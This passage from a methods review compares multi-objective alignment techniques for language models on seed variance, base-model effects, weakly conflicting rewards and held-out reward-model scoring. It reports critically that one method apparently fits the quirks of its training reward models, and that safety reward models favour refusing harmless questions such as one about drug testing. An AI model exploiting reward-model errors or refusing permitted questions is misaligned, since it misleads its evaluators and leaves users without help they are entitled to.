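Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on random variation because they ran five seeds for every method except MORLHF. For humour and helpfulness, the standard deviation of the hypervolume was 11% of the mean for Rewards-in-Context and 5% for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's 27% lead over Bone Soups is much larger than this variation, but its lead on summaries, 1.48 ± 0.11 compared with 1.47 ± 0.03, is small enough to be due to chance.

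Kong and colleagues ran Evolutionary Soups and rewarded soups with three seeds each, and the other methods with one. MOD, rewarded soups and HoE are within about 1% of one another on BeaverTails, so their order there means little. Xie and colleagues repeated the question-answering comparison with three seeds, and Bone Soups beat rewarded soups each time.

Almost all the results come from LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023, and T5-large is even older and smaller. The base model can greatly affect how the methods compare. When Kong and colleagues repeated their BeaverTails ablation with Qwen2-7B, the hypervolume lead of Evolutionary Soups over HoE shrank from 34% to 5%. A better base model may leave less for a combination method to improve.

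Three of the papers also limit assistant answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. The rankings may not hold for long answers, reasoning or tool use, where small errors have more chance to build up.

### When the objectives barely conflict

A method can trace a trade-off only if the objectives conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, using responses from a model trained for neither objective. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models ranked 26% of pairs the same way, so the better response on one objective was usually the worse one on the other. For the summary quality and faithfulness models, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

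When two scores are unrelated, there is little to trade off between them. Suppose half of all summaries capture the main point and half are faithful, independently of each other. A quarter of summaries then meet both objectives. Such a summary is the best choice for every preference that gives both objectives some weight, so all users should get the same policy.

Suppose the two reward scores followed a joint normal distribution with the rank correlations that Lee and colleagues measured (−0.19 for summaries and −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness). About one summary in 200 would then be in the top tenth on both objectives, compared with about one response in 14,000 for harmlessness and helpfulness. Training can therefore find and reinforce good compromises much more easily for summaries. Some trade-off remains because the KL penalty limits how far a policy can move, and improving one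 reward uses up part of that allowance.

In an extreme case, with a DeBERTa-based model replacing the original summary reward model, MAESTRO produced nearly identical responses at every preference, and even separate MORLHF policies spread out only slightly. MAESTRO's collapsed front is therefore close to the right answer here, although on most tasks a front that shrinks to a point means that the model is not responding to the preference.

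Hypervolume on the summarisation task therefore mainly measures how far a method raises both rewards, not how well it balances them. Rescaling the rewards can also make the differences between methods look larger than they are. Kong and colleagues describe most of their summarisation fronts as closely clustered, but after they rescaled each reward to run from 0 to 1, Evolutionary Soups scored 0.63 at one mixed preference and rewarded soups scored 0.44.

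### Scoring with unseen reward models

Most of these results use the same reward models for training and testing, so a method can score higher by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by re-scoring every method's existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed to well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

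They attribute the collapse to its supervised training, which fits the model closely to the quirks of particular reward models. This casts doubt on its second place in the tests by Gu and colleagues, which used the same two reward models for training and scoring. ParetoHqD needs the same check, because it also imitates responses chosen by the reward models that later score it.

Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner of the two datasets because they regard its prompts as harmful and refusal as the correct response. On HH-RLHF, the training reward model favours refusals even of harmless questions. However, examples from Kong and colleagues show that BeaverTails prompts aren't always harmful either. One is "Do you know much about drug testing?" With all the weight on safety, the model refused to answer and received a safety score of 0.81, while an informative answer received 0.69.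 Claude Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, gave both answers full marks for harmlessness. This test used a different safety model from Lee and colleagues', but it has a similar bias towards refusal.

The judge agrees closely with the reward models on many of the refusals, but the agreement is less consistent than Kong and colleagues say. For the question about hacking a computer network, the reward model gave the operational answer 0.91 for helpfulness and the refusal with suggestions 0.65, while the judge gave them 0.45 and 0.40. The published judgments also cover only responses from Evolutionary Soups, so they can't confirm that it beats other methods.

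Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to compare Bone Soups with rewarded soups on factuality and relevance, and Bone Soups did better across the preferences tested. This supports the ranking from the reward models, though the comparison covered only one pair of objectives and a small model.

None of the four papers reports a human evaluation of the competing methods. Xie and colleagues list this among their limitations, and Kong and colleagues leave a full-scale evaluation to future work. Jang and colleagues did use human judges in their earlier study of personalised soups, and those judges reversed GPT-4's verdict in favour of weight averaging.
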